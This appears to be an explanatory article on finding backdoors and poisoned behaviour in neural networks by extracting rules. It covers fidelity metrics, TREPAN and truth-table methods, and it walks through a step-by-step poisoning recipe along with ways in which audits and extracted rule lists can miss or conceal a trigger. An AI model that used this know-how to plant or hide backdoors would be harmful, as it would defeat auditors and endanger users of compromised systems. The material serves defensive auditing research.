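# Extracting rules from neural networks to find backdoors and poisoned behaviour

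## What a backdoor hides and what extracted rules can show

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into readable if-then statements that reproduce its behaviour. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A network with a backdoor answers normally on inputs without the trigger, so its owner sees no failures to investigate. The network's inner workings are also long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. If the planted behaviour amounts to a rule such as "if this value appears, answer benign", rule extraction might expose it in a security audit.

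### Networks and poisoned training data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. It might sort pictures of handwritten digits into 0 to 9, or network connections into "benign" and "malicious". In a neural network, layers of small computing units, the neurons, do this work. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation, and it goes on to the next layer. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the step for a whole layer as

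a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i),

where a_{i−1} holds the activations of the layer before, w_i the weights, b_i the biases and φ the function. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer gives a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the output.

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs closely match the known labels of a set of examples. The network's behaviour therefore comes from those examples, and anyone who can tamper with them can shape it. Such tampering is called poisoning. Gu and colleagues used it as follows to plant a backdoor in a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

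1. The attacker chooses a trigger and a target label, the output that the trigger should produce. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, a spot which they had checked was dark in every clean image (an image without the trigger).
2. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them and adds the copies to the training set. The clean originals stay in.
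3. The attacker gives each stamped copy a false label. A stamped 1, for example, gets the label 5.
4. Training runs on the mixture. The network fits the clean images and the stamped ones together, since nothing in the procedure distinguishes them.
5. The customer receives the network, tests it, accepts it and puts it to use. From then on the attacker can set off the false answer by presenting a stamped input.

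Gu and colleagues ran the single-pixel attack for all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. The networks failed to give the attacker's digit on at most 0.09% of stamped images. Gu and colleagues also backdoored networks that classify photographs of US traffic signs, and these labelled more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. They then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

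*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls the share of poisoned examples in the training set the poisoning ratio. A ratio of 10% was enough in the digit experiments. In a variant called the clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. Defenders have studied this variant much less. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only against attacks with false labels.

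### Why a good test score proves little

Test accuracy is an average over the test inputs, so if a share q of them contains the trigger, the backdoor can lower measured accuracy by at most q. If one input in ten thousand contains the trigger, that is a hundredth of a percentage point. In the digit experiment, where the trigger is a corner pixel, q is zero, and a larger test set of the same kind would leave it at zero. The attacker can choose a trigger that is unlikely to appear in the customer's test data without seeing that data.

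The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output, would reveal the attack. Guo and colleagues leave out inputs that truly belong to the target class, because the model should give them that label anyway. Measuring the rate requires the trigger, which the attacker has and the owner does not. For a poisoned classifier of German road signs, *AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack success rate of 97.24% and an accuracy on clean images of 96.29%, and an ordinary test would measure only the accuracy.

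Text classifiers have the same weakness. The trigger can be a word, a sentence construction or a kind of context instead of a visible mark, as *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) notes.

Further training by the customer may not remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as a customer adapting a ready-made model might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a clean original. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%.

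### A small network with a backdoor

An attacker who poisons the training data of an intrusion detector can later evade it by putting the trigger into his traffic. This example comes from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), produced by a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The network below illustrates the case in miniature, with weights set by hand instead of by training. Later sections return to it.

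The network has four inputs, x1, x2, x3 and t, each of them 0 or 1. One can think of x1, x2 and x3 as three warning signs in a connection and of t as an otherwise meaningless marker. The correct label is "malicious" when at least two of the three warning signs are 1, and "benign" otherwise. There are two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output):

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(t)

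The network flags the input as malicious when the score h1 − 3·h2 − 0.5 is positive.

| Warning signs present | h1 | Score when t = 0 | Output when t = 0 | Score when t = 1 | Output when t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | benign | −3.5 | benign |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | benign | −3.5 | benign |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | malicious | −2.5 | benign |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | malicious | −1.5 | benign |

With t = 0, the network classifies all eight possible inputs correctly. With t = 1, it never flags an input, because h1 is at most 2 and h2 is 1, so the score is at most 2 − 3 − 0.5 = −1.5. Four of the eight inputs with t = 1 should be labelled malicious, but the network labels all four benign, so the attack success rate is 100%. The detector would still get a perfect score on a test set drawn from traffic without the marker.

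The different roles of h1 and h2 follow Gu and colleagues' explanation of why backdoors are possible. They imagine one network that performs the intended task, another that detects the trigger, and a final layer that lets the trigger detector override the first network's output. A real attacker usually cannot add parts to the customer's architecture, so they have to train weights that do both jobs within it.

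In their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (a layer that detects patterns in an image) that became active only when the trigger was present. They found dedicated trigger detectors in the first layer of their digit networks, but found no such detectors in the first layer of the traffic-sign networks. An auditor therefore cannot count on the trigger detector being in a particular layer.

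### What counts as a rule

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, defines a rule as a statement φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where x is the input, N(x) is the network's output, φ is a condition on the input and ψ is a condition on the output. A rule applies to the network if it holds for every possible input. "If t = 1, then the output is benign" applies to the small network. "If x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, then the output is malicious" holds on all clean inputs but not on every possible input, so it does not apply.

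Rules come in several forms. The plainest is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all be true. Three of them cover every case in which the small network raises its flag:

- if t = 0 and x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, then malicious
- if t = 0 and x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, then malicious
- if t = 0 and x2 = 1 and x3 = 1, then malicious

A decision tree tests such conditions in sequence, and the result of each test determines the next one. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is a conjunction. A tree for the small network could test t first. If t = 1, it would output "benign" immediately, and if t = 0, it would go on to test the warning signs.

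The third common form counts conditions, as in "if at least M of these N conditions are true, then ...". Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, adopted it after noticing how often their extracted conjunctions repeated one another. In one of their examples, four rules become "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A". Setting M equal to N gives an ordinary conjunction, and M = 1 means that any one condition is enough. For the small network, the three conjunctions above become "if t = 0 and at least 2 of {x1, x2, x3} are 1, then malicious". A condition may also combine several weighted inputs, as in "if x1 + 2·x2 < 3". Wurm calls rules with such conditions oblique rules. They can follow a network's boundaries more closely, but they are harder to understand quickly.

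Two neurons are easy to turn into rules by eye, but the digit classifier in *BadNets*, which is small by current standards, has about 280,000 weights. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) describe difficulties beyond size in *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic explanations for neural networks. A network's behaviour is spread over many weights at once, and each layer transforms the output of the one before, so a small change can have effects that are hard to trace. Stan and colleagues also warn that writing something as a rule does not make it understandable. A list of thousands of long conjunctions would be as hard for an auditor to understand as the weights.

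### Three families of extraction methods

The usual classification goes back to Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, who set it out in 1995 in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. It sorts methods by how far they look inside the network:

- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a closed box and derive rules from its inputs and outputs alone.
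- Decompositional methods derive rules for individual neurons from their weights and activations, then combine these into rules that link input to output.
- Eclectic methods mix the two, using some information from inside the network to find rules that link input directly to output.

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 81 extraction methods, most of them suited to networks with few layers. Three of them explain one decision at a time, and the rest try to describe the whole network. The review dates the earliest method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then faded, but has returned in recent years with the wider concern about explaining neural networks.

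The classic extraction methods were developed for other purposes, about two decades before *BadNets* and the other first demonstrations of backdoors in deep networks in 2017. Towell and Shavlik wanted to improve existing expert knowledge, and used test problems from molecular biology. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, wanted to give users grounds for confidence in a network and to help scientists learn from the patterns it had found. A short description that matches the network on nearly all ordinary inputs serves both aims well. But an auditor is looking for exceptions to the network's usual behaviour, which a short description may well leave out. This is one reason why high fidelity, meaning that the rules and the network agree on a large share of inputs, can mislead.

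### What the auditor has to work with

The methods a defender can use depend on what they have access to. In security research, white-box access means having the weights, the training procedure and the training data, black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read outputs, and grey-box access is anything in between. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act only after training has finished, which is when most people who audit someone else's model start work. These auditors have different combinations of resources, so it helps to consider each resource separately.

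An auditor with minimal access can only query the model, and may get back only a label, which carries little information. Some language models also give a reason or quote the evidence for their label. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* audits models by checking whether the reason they give is grounded in the input. The auditor must also choose which queries to send. Craven and Shavlik's method, TREPAN, needs no access to the network's internals, but it uses the training data to generate realistic artificial queries.

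An auditor who has a model's weights can examine individual neurons, and may not need to run the model at all. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) searches for the trigger's words in the weights of fine-tuned language models (models trained further for a special purpose), so the auditor does not have to run untrusted software on guessed inputs. However, Reese and colleagues report that statistical analysis of weights worked best on smaller models and when a set of reference models was available, and was much less effective on large, complex models.

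An auditor with the training data could count the examples that satisfy a suspicious condition and look at their labels. Buyers of finished models often have no access to that data, so the US programme concentrated on inspecting the model itself. Even when the data is available, the auditor does not know in advance whether it is poisoned.

A clean reference model, trained for the same task by someone the auditor trusts, helps to distinguish a backdoor from ordinary weakness. On Swedish traffic signs, the backdoored network was 61.6% accurate on triggered images. That figure alone is little evidence of a backdoor, since a sticker might confuse any classifier. But the honestly trained network was 70.2% accurate on triggered images, only 2.5 points below its accuracy on clean ones, so the sticker alone does not explain the backdoored network's drop in accuracy.

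Abad and colleagues treat it as standard that the defender also has trusted clean inputs. These show how the model behaves normally, but they contain no trigger. An auditor who also has a few suspected inputs, perhaps from an incident or odd test results, is much better placed. Usman and colleagues start from a correctly labelled test set in which a small share of the inputs is poisoned. A poisoned model is accurate on clean data, so most of the inputs it gets wrong are likely to be poisoned. The auditor can look for what these inputs have in common without knowing the target label beforehand.

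## How to judge extracted rules: fidelity, test accuracy and recovery of the trigger

Researchers usually report two scores for extracted rules. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output, and test accuracy is the share of held-out inputs on which the rules give the correct label. The two scores tend to be close for an accurate network, because its output is usually the correct label. Differences between them come from inputs that the network gets wrong, including those that trigger a backdoor.

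### Two averages over a chosen set of inputs

Let R(x) be the output of the rules for input x, N(x) the network's output and y(x) the correct label. For a set X of inputs,

fidelity of R on X = (number of x in X with R(x) = N(x)) / (number of x in X)

accuracy of R on X = (number of x in X with R(x) = y(x)) / (number of x in X)

*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) gives equivalent formulas, with the test set as X. Replacing R with N in the second formula gives the network's own accuracy.

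If the rules and the network disagree on a share d of the inputs in X, their accuracies on X differ by at most d. The complete rule lists in *NN2Rules* (2022) always agree with the network, so they have the same test accuracy. But rules and network can both be 95% accurate and still disagree on 10% of the inputs, if they never get the same input wrong.

Both scores depend on X as much as on the rules. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) studied how an outsider can copy a model by querying it. They define fidelity relative to a distribution of inputs that the copier chooses. Ordinary data is the natural choice, but they point out that someone preparing an attack would care more about altered inputs. A copy has 100% fidelity on every distribution only if it gives the same output as the original on every possible input,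 and they call such a copy functionally equivalent.

Measuring fidelity on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space tests combinations that ordinary data never contains, but it can still miss a trigger. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, copied decision trees and measured fidelity both on a test set and on 3,000 uniform inputs. If the trigger is a single value of a feature with thousands of possible values, a sample of that size may well miss it. For some networks, the number of queries needed to find the exceptional inputs grows exponentially with the network's width.

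### Rules for replacing a network and rules for understanding it

When Zhou wrote, researchers usually judged extracted rules by four criteria from the 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle: fidelity, accuracy, consistency (rules from different training sessions classify test inputs the same way) and comprehensibility. Zhou had run into a practical problem with these criteria. Depending on its settings, an algorithm he had helped to develop produced rules with either high fidelity and moderate accuracy or moderate fidelity and high accuracy, and it was unclear which to prefer.

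Fidelity and test accuracy conflict on inputs that the network gets wrong. If the rules reproduce the network's wrong answer, they lose accuracy, and if they give the correct one, they lose fidelity. A better extraction algorithm cannot remove this conflict as long as the network makes mistakes.

Zhou's solution was to separate two purposes for extracting rules. Some people want an accurate, readable classifier and train a network only to help them find one. Since they can then discard the network, Zhou says they should judge the rules by accuracy and ignore fidelity. Others will keep the network and want to know how it works. For them, Zhou recommends fidelity and calls accuracy "useless". He says they should not want rules that are more accurate than the network, because such rules do not describe what the network does. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting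 a Black Box Agent?*, calls getting more accurate rules "an actively bad result" in this case, since they may obscure the network's limitations.

Bewley also gives an example of how far the two purposes can diverge. He and his colleagues had fitted decision trees to imitate programs that drive a simulated car. The largest trees matched the original program on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A medium-sized tree would therefore suit someone who wanted a safe driver, while a large one would be more useful for investigating why the original program crashes.

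A backdoor audit has the second purpose. The customer will run the network, not the rules, so the auditor needs to know what this particular network does. The scores also conflict more sharply than usual here, because an attacker plants a backdoor to make the network give wrong answers. Zhou regarded understanding the network as the secondary goal of rule extraction, and he cites half a dozen studies in which the rules were more accurate than the network. An auditor should treat that result as a warning, because wherever the rules are right and the network is wrong, the rules have left out something the network does.

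### Scoring two rules for the small network

The small intrusion detector from the previous section makes the difference concrete. It should flag every input with at least two of the warning signs x1, x2 and x3, but it never does so when the marker t is 1. Suppose that two extraction methods each return one rule, and that every input which does not satisfy the rule counts as benign:

- Short rule: if at least two of {x1, x2, x3} are 1, then malicious.
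- Full rule: if t = 0 and at least two of {x1, x2, x3} are 1, then malicious.

| Inputs used for scoring | Fidelity of short rule | Accuracy of short rule | Fidelity of full rule | Accuracy of full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t is always 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| t = 1 in 1% of inputs, warning signs uniform | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| All 16 possible inputs, equally weighted | 75% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
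| Only inputs with t = 1, equally weighted | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Only inputs with t = 1 that are truly malicious | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The short rule and the network disagree on four of the 16 possible inputs, those with t = 1 and at least two warning signs, so they agree on 75%. If t = 1 in only 1% of inputs, half of those inputs have at least two warning signs, so the disagreement falls to 0.5%.

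The two rules score the same on clean data, so an auditor who prefers simpler rules would choose the short one, which contains no sign of the backdoor. If the test set contains a few triggered inputs with their correct labels, the short rule will score higher than the long one. A copy of a much larger model can also lose the backdoor while remaining accurate. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used only clean images to train a copy of a backdoored image classifier. The copy was as accurate as a copy of a classifier without a backdoor, but the attack success rate fell from 99.11% to 0.11%.

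Bewley suggests also measuring fidelity on selected inputs that bear on a particular question. For a backdoor audit, these are the inputs with the trigger, and triggered fidelity is fidelity measured on them alone. In the fourth row of the table, the short rule's triggered fidelity is 50%, which seems high for a rule that has no condition on t. It is this high because half of the triggered inputs are truly benign, and on those the short rule and the backdoor give the same answer. As with the attack success rate, it makes sense to leave out inputs that truly belong to the target class. On triggered inputs that are truly malicious, the short rule's fidelity is zero.

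### How much a high fidelity score can conceal

Let p be the share of triggered inputs in the test set. Overall fidelity is then a weighted average:

overall fidelity = (1 − p) · (fidelity on clean inputs) + p · (triggered fidelity)

Rules that match the network on every clean input and on no triggered input have an overall fidelity of 1 − p. So rules with no condition on the trigger can always reach at least 1 − p, and they can score higher if some triggered inputs would get the target label even without the trigger. In the second row of the table, p is 0.01 and the short rule's triggered fidelity is 0.5, so its overall fidelity is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995.

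The formula also gives the least triggered fidelity that a given overall score guarantees:

triggered fidelity ≥ 1 − (1 − overall fidelity) / p

If 1% of the test inputs contain the trigger, an overall fidelity of 99.9% guarantees a fidelity of at least 90% on those inputs. An overall fidelity of 99% gives no guarantee for them, because the rules could disagree with the network on every triggered input and agree on all the others. If the test set contains no triggered inputs, even 100% fidelity provides no evidence about the trigger.

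Overall accuracy can mislead even on a test set with plenty of triggered inputs if one class is much larger than the other. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, planted a backdoor in a network-traffic detector by tampering with 1% of the data. Inserting the trigger value into the test traffic reduced the detector's overall accuracy only from 99.29% to 97.79%, but reduced its accuracy on malicious traffic from 91.34% to 5.19%. Overall accuracy changed little because only about 2% of the test traffic was malicious.

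Fidelity has the same problem. Suppose an auditor extracted rules from this detector, and the rules labelled all traffic correctly. They would agree with the detector exactly where it is right, so their fidelity would equal its accuracy. On triggered traffic as a whole, fidelity would be high, at 97.79%, even though the rules missed the backdoor completely. The failure would show only on triggered malicious traffic, where fidelity would be 5.19%.

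So far the backdoor has been left out of the rules by accident, but someone could also remove it on purpose. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagined a company having to explain an unfair model to an auditor. They wrote a program that generates many rule lists imitating the model and favours those that look fair. On data about incomes and repeat offending, it found rule lists that had high fidelity to the model but were considerably less unfair. This works because many different rule lists can have nearly the same fidelity, so the company can pick one that looks fair. A vendor could presumably hide a backdoor in the same way, and more easily, since leaving out a rare trigger lowers fidelity so little. Auditors who receive a set of rules with a model should therefore extract their own.

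### Measures for experiments with a known planted rule

Researchers who plant a rule in a model can check directly whether an extraction method recovers it. Sovrano (2025) did this with language models in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), using two measures that also work for other kinds of model.

Mean reciprocal rank measures exact recovery. The extraction method returns its rules in order of importance, and the researcher looks for the first one that has exactly the planted condition and affects the planted output. If that rule is in position r, its reciprocal rank is 1/r. With a cutoff k, the reciprocal rank is 0 if r is greater than k or if the rule is missing. The mean over all planted rules is MRR@k. Say a researcher plants three rules, and the method returns one in first place, one in fourth place and the third not at all.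 Then

MRR@10 = (1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.42

MRR@3 = (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.33

A high value means that an auditor who reads the list from the top will come to the planted rules early.

Exact matching is a strict test. In the traffic detector, the trigger was a value of 66 for the highest "time to live" of a connection's packets, which otherwise ranged from 62 to 64. A rule with the condition "above 65" would pick out the same connections as "equal to 66", but it would not count as an exact match. Sovrano reports that most of the misses in his experiments were near misses, in which at least one condition or threshold differed from the planted one.

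The second measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), gives credit for such near misses. It compares the inputs that satisfy the extracted condition with the inputs that contain the trigger. Let a be the number of inputs for which both are true, b the number that satisfy the condition but lack the trigger, c the number that contain the trigger but do not satisfy the condition, and d the number for which neither is true. Then

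MCC = (a·d − b·c) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

The MCC is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for a condition unrelated to the trigger and −1 for a condition that is true exactly when the trigger is absent. For example, if 10 of 1,000 inputs contain the trigger and a rule's condition holds for 8 of these 10 and for 2 others, then a = 8, b = 2, c = 2 and d = 988, and the MCC is 7,900/9,900, or about 0.80. Simple agreement is 99.6%, only slightly above the 99% that a condition that is never true would reach. The MCC formula gives 0/0 for such a condition, which is counted as 0 by convention.

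The same rule can score quite differently on the two measures. Suppose a method returns "if t = 1 and x1 = 1, then benign" for the small network, where the planted rule is "if t = 1, then benign". Exact recovery is zero, but over the 16 possible inputs, a = 4, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 8, which gives an MCC of 0.58. The rule would still be very useful to an auditor, who would only have to notice that x1 is unnecessary.

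Neither measure can be used in a real audit, because the auditor doesn't know the planted rule. Both can help the auditor choose a method beforehand. For example, the auditor could plant a backdoor in a network of the same kind as the suspect one and see whether the method recovers it. Success would be encouraging only for triggers of a similar type and rarity.

### The number and length of the rules

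An auditor also has to read the rules. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list the usual measures of readability as the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. These vary widely between methods, and longer lists are not always more faithful. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods on a benchmark called MAGIC. ECLAIRE, an older method, produced on average 392 conjunctions with a fidelity of 87.4%, while the paper's own method produced 6 with a fidelity of 90.8%. Six short rules are easier to check, but they disagree with the network on 9.2% of inputs, so they could miss a backdoor that affects 1%.

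At the other extreme, the methods that Sovrano compared returned between 648 and 4,090 rules for each language model. At one minute per rule, the longest list would take 68 hours to read. Few auditors will finish it, so it matters a great deal which rules come first and which the method leaves out. Three common practices make a rare trigger harder to find.

The first is ranking by support, the number of inputs that satisfy a rule's condition. RuleFit, a widely used extraction method, multiplies each rule's weight by a factor that depends on the rule's support. For rare rules, the factor is roughly the square root of the share of inputs they cover, or about 0.1 for a rule that covers 1% of inputs and 0.01 for one that covers 0.01%. Sovrano dropped this factor from his own method because a planted trigger may affect only a few inputs.

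Shortening the list has a similar effect. *NN2Rules* reports that the first few rules account for most of the fidelity, so an auditor can cut the list drastically and keep a good score. But this removes the rules that contribute little to fidelity on the available data, which are likely to include a backdoor rule.

Other methods penalise length while they search. The rule learner that Aïvodji and colleagues adapted, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

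share of inputs misclassified + λ · (number of rules),

where λ is a penalty that the user sets. In extraction, "misclassified" means that the list disagrees with the network. Suppose that each rule may test only one condition, that "at least two warning signs" counts as one condition, and that t = 1 in 1% of inputs. The list "if t = 1, then benign; else if at least two warning signs, then malicious; else benign" has two rules and a default answer, and it matches the small network perfectly. Without its first rule, it disagrees with the network on 0.5% of inputs. Removing that rule therefore raises the first term by 0.005 and lowers the second by λ. With any λ above 0.005, the search prefers the list without the backdoor.

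An auditor should therefore accept more rules than a scientist or business user would, and look at the rare ones separately instead of leaving them at the bottom of the list.

### What an audit report should state

A single fidelity figure is almost impossible to interpret, so a report on extracted rules needs at least the following:

- **The inputs used.** The report should give their number and source, and state whether any of them contain a suspected trigger. It should also state whether they played a part in extracting the rules, since rules usually fit those inputs better than new ones.
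- **Overall fidelity.** The auditor should calculate it for the rules in the form that people will read, after any shortening or translation.
- **Fidelity for each class.** The report should specify whether "class" means the correct label or the network's output. Over all 16 inputs to the small network, the short rule has a fidelity of 50% on truly malicious inputs, but 100% on the inputs that the network calls malicious.
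- **Fidelity for each region.** A region is a part of the input space, such as all inputs with a certain value of one feature.
- **Triggered fidelity, where the auditor suspects a trigger.** The main figure should cover only triggered inputs from outside the suspected target class.

The warning about translated rules comes from work on networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier method with a reported fidelity of 66% on a set of molecules. Its developers had calculated that score on the method's internal abstract concepts, which were then translated into fragments of molecules for people to read. None of the fragments was chemically valid or matched a molecule in the data. *LogicXGNN* proposes scoring the final explanations instead. It also counts an input as a disagreement when no rule applies to it or when rules for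 different classes apply at once, which is sensible for audits too.

Fidelity by region can point to a trigger that nobody suspected. For the short rule and the small network, fidelity is 87.5% on inputs with x1 = 0 and 62.5% on inputs with x1 = 1, and the figures are the same for x2 and x3. For t, fidelity is 100% on inputs with t = 0 and 50% on inputs with t = 1. All the disagreements are on inputs with t = 1, which gives the auditor a good reason to look at t. The list of disagreements is therefore worth keeping, even when the rules leave out the backdoor. This only works if the data contains inputs with t = 1.

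Each of these figures should come with the number of inputs used to compute it, because the groups of interest are often small. If the rules agree with the network on all 30 independently sampled triggered inputs, the observed triggered fidelity is 100%, but the true figure could be as low as about 90% at the usual 95% confidence level.

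## Extracting rules from inputs and outputs alone

An auditor who can only send inputs to a network and read its answers can still extract rules. The usual way is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run the network on each input and record its answer. The correct labels play no part, since the surrogate should copy the network's mistakes too.
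3. Fit a decision tree or a rule list to the recorded answers.
4. Read each path from the top of the tree to an end point as a rule.

Fitting a tree means choosing, at each point, the test that best separates the answers. A common measure of this is information gain. If the network calls a share q of a group of inputs malicious, the group's entropy is

H(q) = −q · log₂(q) − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q),

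which is 1 when the answers are evenly split and 0 when they are all the same. The information gain of a test is the group's entropy minus the average entropy of the subgroups that the test creates, weighted by their size.

Step 1 largely determines whether a trigger appears in the extracted rules. The small intrusion detector, for example, never flags an input when the marker t is 1. If the auditor queries all 16 possible inputs, a test of t gains 0.31 and a test of any single warning sign gains 0.06. The tree therefore starts with t, and the first rule the auditor reads is "if t = 1, then benign". If t = 1 in only 1% of the queries, a test of t gains 0.01 and a test of a warning sign gains 0.18. The tree then starts with the warning signs, and a limit on its size may prevent it from testing t at all.

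### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN is the founding example of this approach. Ordinary tree-fitting programs run short of data as the tree grows, because every test divides the remaining examples into smaller groups. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by generating new inputs and using the network to classify them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it needed at least 1,000 inputs before it chose a test, so if only 60 training examples reached a branch, it would generate another 940 inputs that met the branch's conditions.

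In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), TREPAN generates these inputs by picking a value for each feature separately, with the frequencies found in the training data. This loses any connection between features, so TREPAN re-estimates the frequencies within a branch if the data there look significantly different.

TREPAN's tests can be M-of-N conditions. It starts with the best single condition and tries adding others, either leaving M unchanged or raising it by one. For the small network, it could go from "x1 = 1" to "2 of {x1, x2}" and then to "2 of {x1, x2, x3}". Such tests keep the trees small. In recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests, compared with 155 for C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. Over four datasets, TREPAN's fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. *Interpreting Blackbox Models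 via Model Extraction* (2017) also chose extra queries while fitting a tree, and achieved higher fidelity than two standard tree methods at every tree size it compared.

Several of TREPAN's design choices make an auditor's job harder. TREPAN decides where to extend the tree next by multiplying the share of inputs that reach each end point by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. An end point that receives 1% of inputs and is always wrong gets the same priority as one that receives 20% and is wrong 5% of the time. The trees in the experiments could have at most 15 tests, so TREPAN might never extend low-priority end points.

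TREPAN also stops extending a branch once it estimates with 95% confidence that the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the inputs that reach it. Suppose t = 1 in 1% of the data, and TREPAN has just split the small network's inputs on "at least 2 of {x1, x2, x3}". The network flags 99% of the inputs that pass this test, so TREPAN stops there, and the tree contains no test of t.

The most serious problem is the choice of queries. Craven considered drawing them uniformly from the whole input space, but wanted the tree to be most faithful where real examples are likely. If t is always 0 in the training data, TREPAN never generates a query with t = 1.

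### Listing every input

When a network takes only a few true-or-false features as input, the auditor can query every possible input instead of sampling. With d features there are 2^d inputs, and recording the network's output for each one gives a truth table.

*Rule Extraction from Neural Networks and Other Classifiers Applied to XSS Detection* (Mereani and Howe, 2021) extracts rules this way from networks that detect cross-site scripting (XSS). In an XSS attack, an attacker gets a website to pass a malicious script to other visitors, whose browsers then run it. The networks classify text submitted to a website as malicious or benign. Each input feature records whether the text contains a particular word or symbol, such as "alert", "eval" or "<". Mereani and Howe selected the 34 most useful of 62 such features, then trained one network on all 34 and another on the top 16.

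The table for the 16-feature network has 65,536 rows, one for each possible input. The network classifies 41,549 of them as malicious and 23,987 as benign. Mereani and Howe shortened the table with the Quine–McCluskey method, which takes two rows that have the same answer and differ in only one feature, and merges them into one row without that feature. It repeats this until no more merges are possible, then selects merged rows that together cover the table. In the small network's table, the eight rows with t = 1 merge into four, then two, then one, which gives the rule "if t = 1, then benign". For the 16-feature network, the method produced 2,560 rules for "benign", and any text that matches none of them is classified as malicious. These rules have 100% fidelity across all possible inputs.

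A trigger that is rare in practice is not rare in a complete table. If it consists of three feature values, it appears in an eighth of the rows, even if those values never occur together in real submissions. A backdoor that always works will therefore usually appear as a rule with no more than three conditions. An auditor with 2,560 rules can sort them by length and start with the shortest ones for the suspected target label.

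With 34 features, the table would have about 17 billion rows. At a million queries a second, an auditor running such a small network on their own computer could fill the table in about five hours, though simplifying it would be much harder. Mereani and Howe considered a full table infeasible and approximated it with a table of only the top 16 features. For each row, they filled in the other 18 features with values from 1,024 randomly chosen training scripts, queried the network on all 1,024 combinations and recorded the majority answer.

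This took more than five days and gave 2,488 rules, which were 99.90% accurate on the test scripts, compared with 99.88% for the network. A faster version started with 32 scripts per row and added more only when the vote was close. It took about three hours and gave 2,766 rules that were 99.87% accurate.

Mereani and Howe report accuracy but not fidelity, but their first set of rules was slightly more accurate than the network, so the rules and the network must disagree on some inputs. The majority vote would also hide a backdoor whose trigger is among the other 18 features. If 1% of the training scripts contain the trigger, about 10 of the 1,024 combinations in each row will produce the attacker's answer, and the rest will outvote them. With only 32 scripts, there is a 72% chance that none contains the trigger.

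An auditor using this method should keep the minority answers and check what those inputs have in common. Mereani and Howe found that close votes came almost entirely from combinations of features that did not occur in their test data. They could ignore such combinations, but an attacker might well choose one as a trigger. In their first paper on the method, *Exact and Approximate Rule Extraction from Neural Networks with Boolean Features*, they also considered filling in the remaining features at random, but rejected this because the resulting inputs did not resemble likely scripts.

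### How many queries it takes to meet a trigger

Suppose that a random query contains the trigger with probability p. Then n independent queries all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, this must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If p is 1%, the auditor needs 299 queries. With 100 queries, the chance of missing the trigger completely is still 37%.

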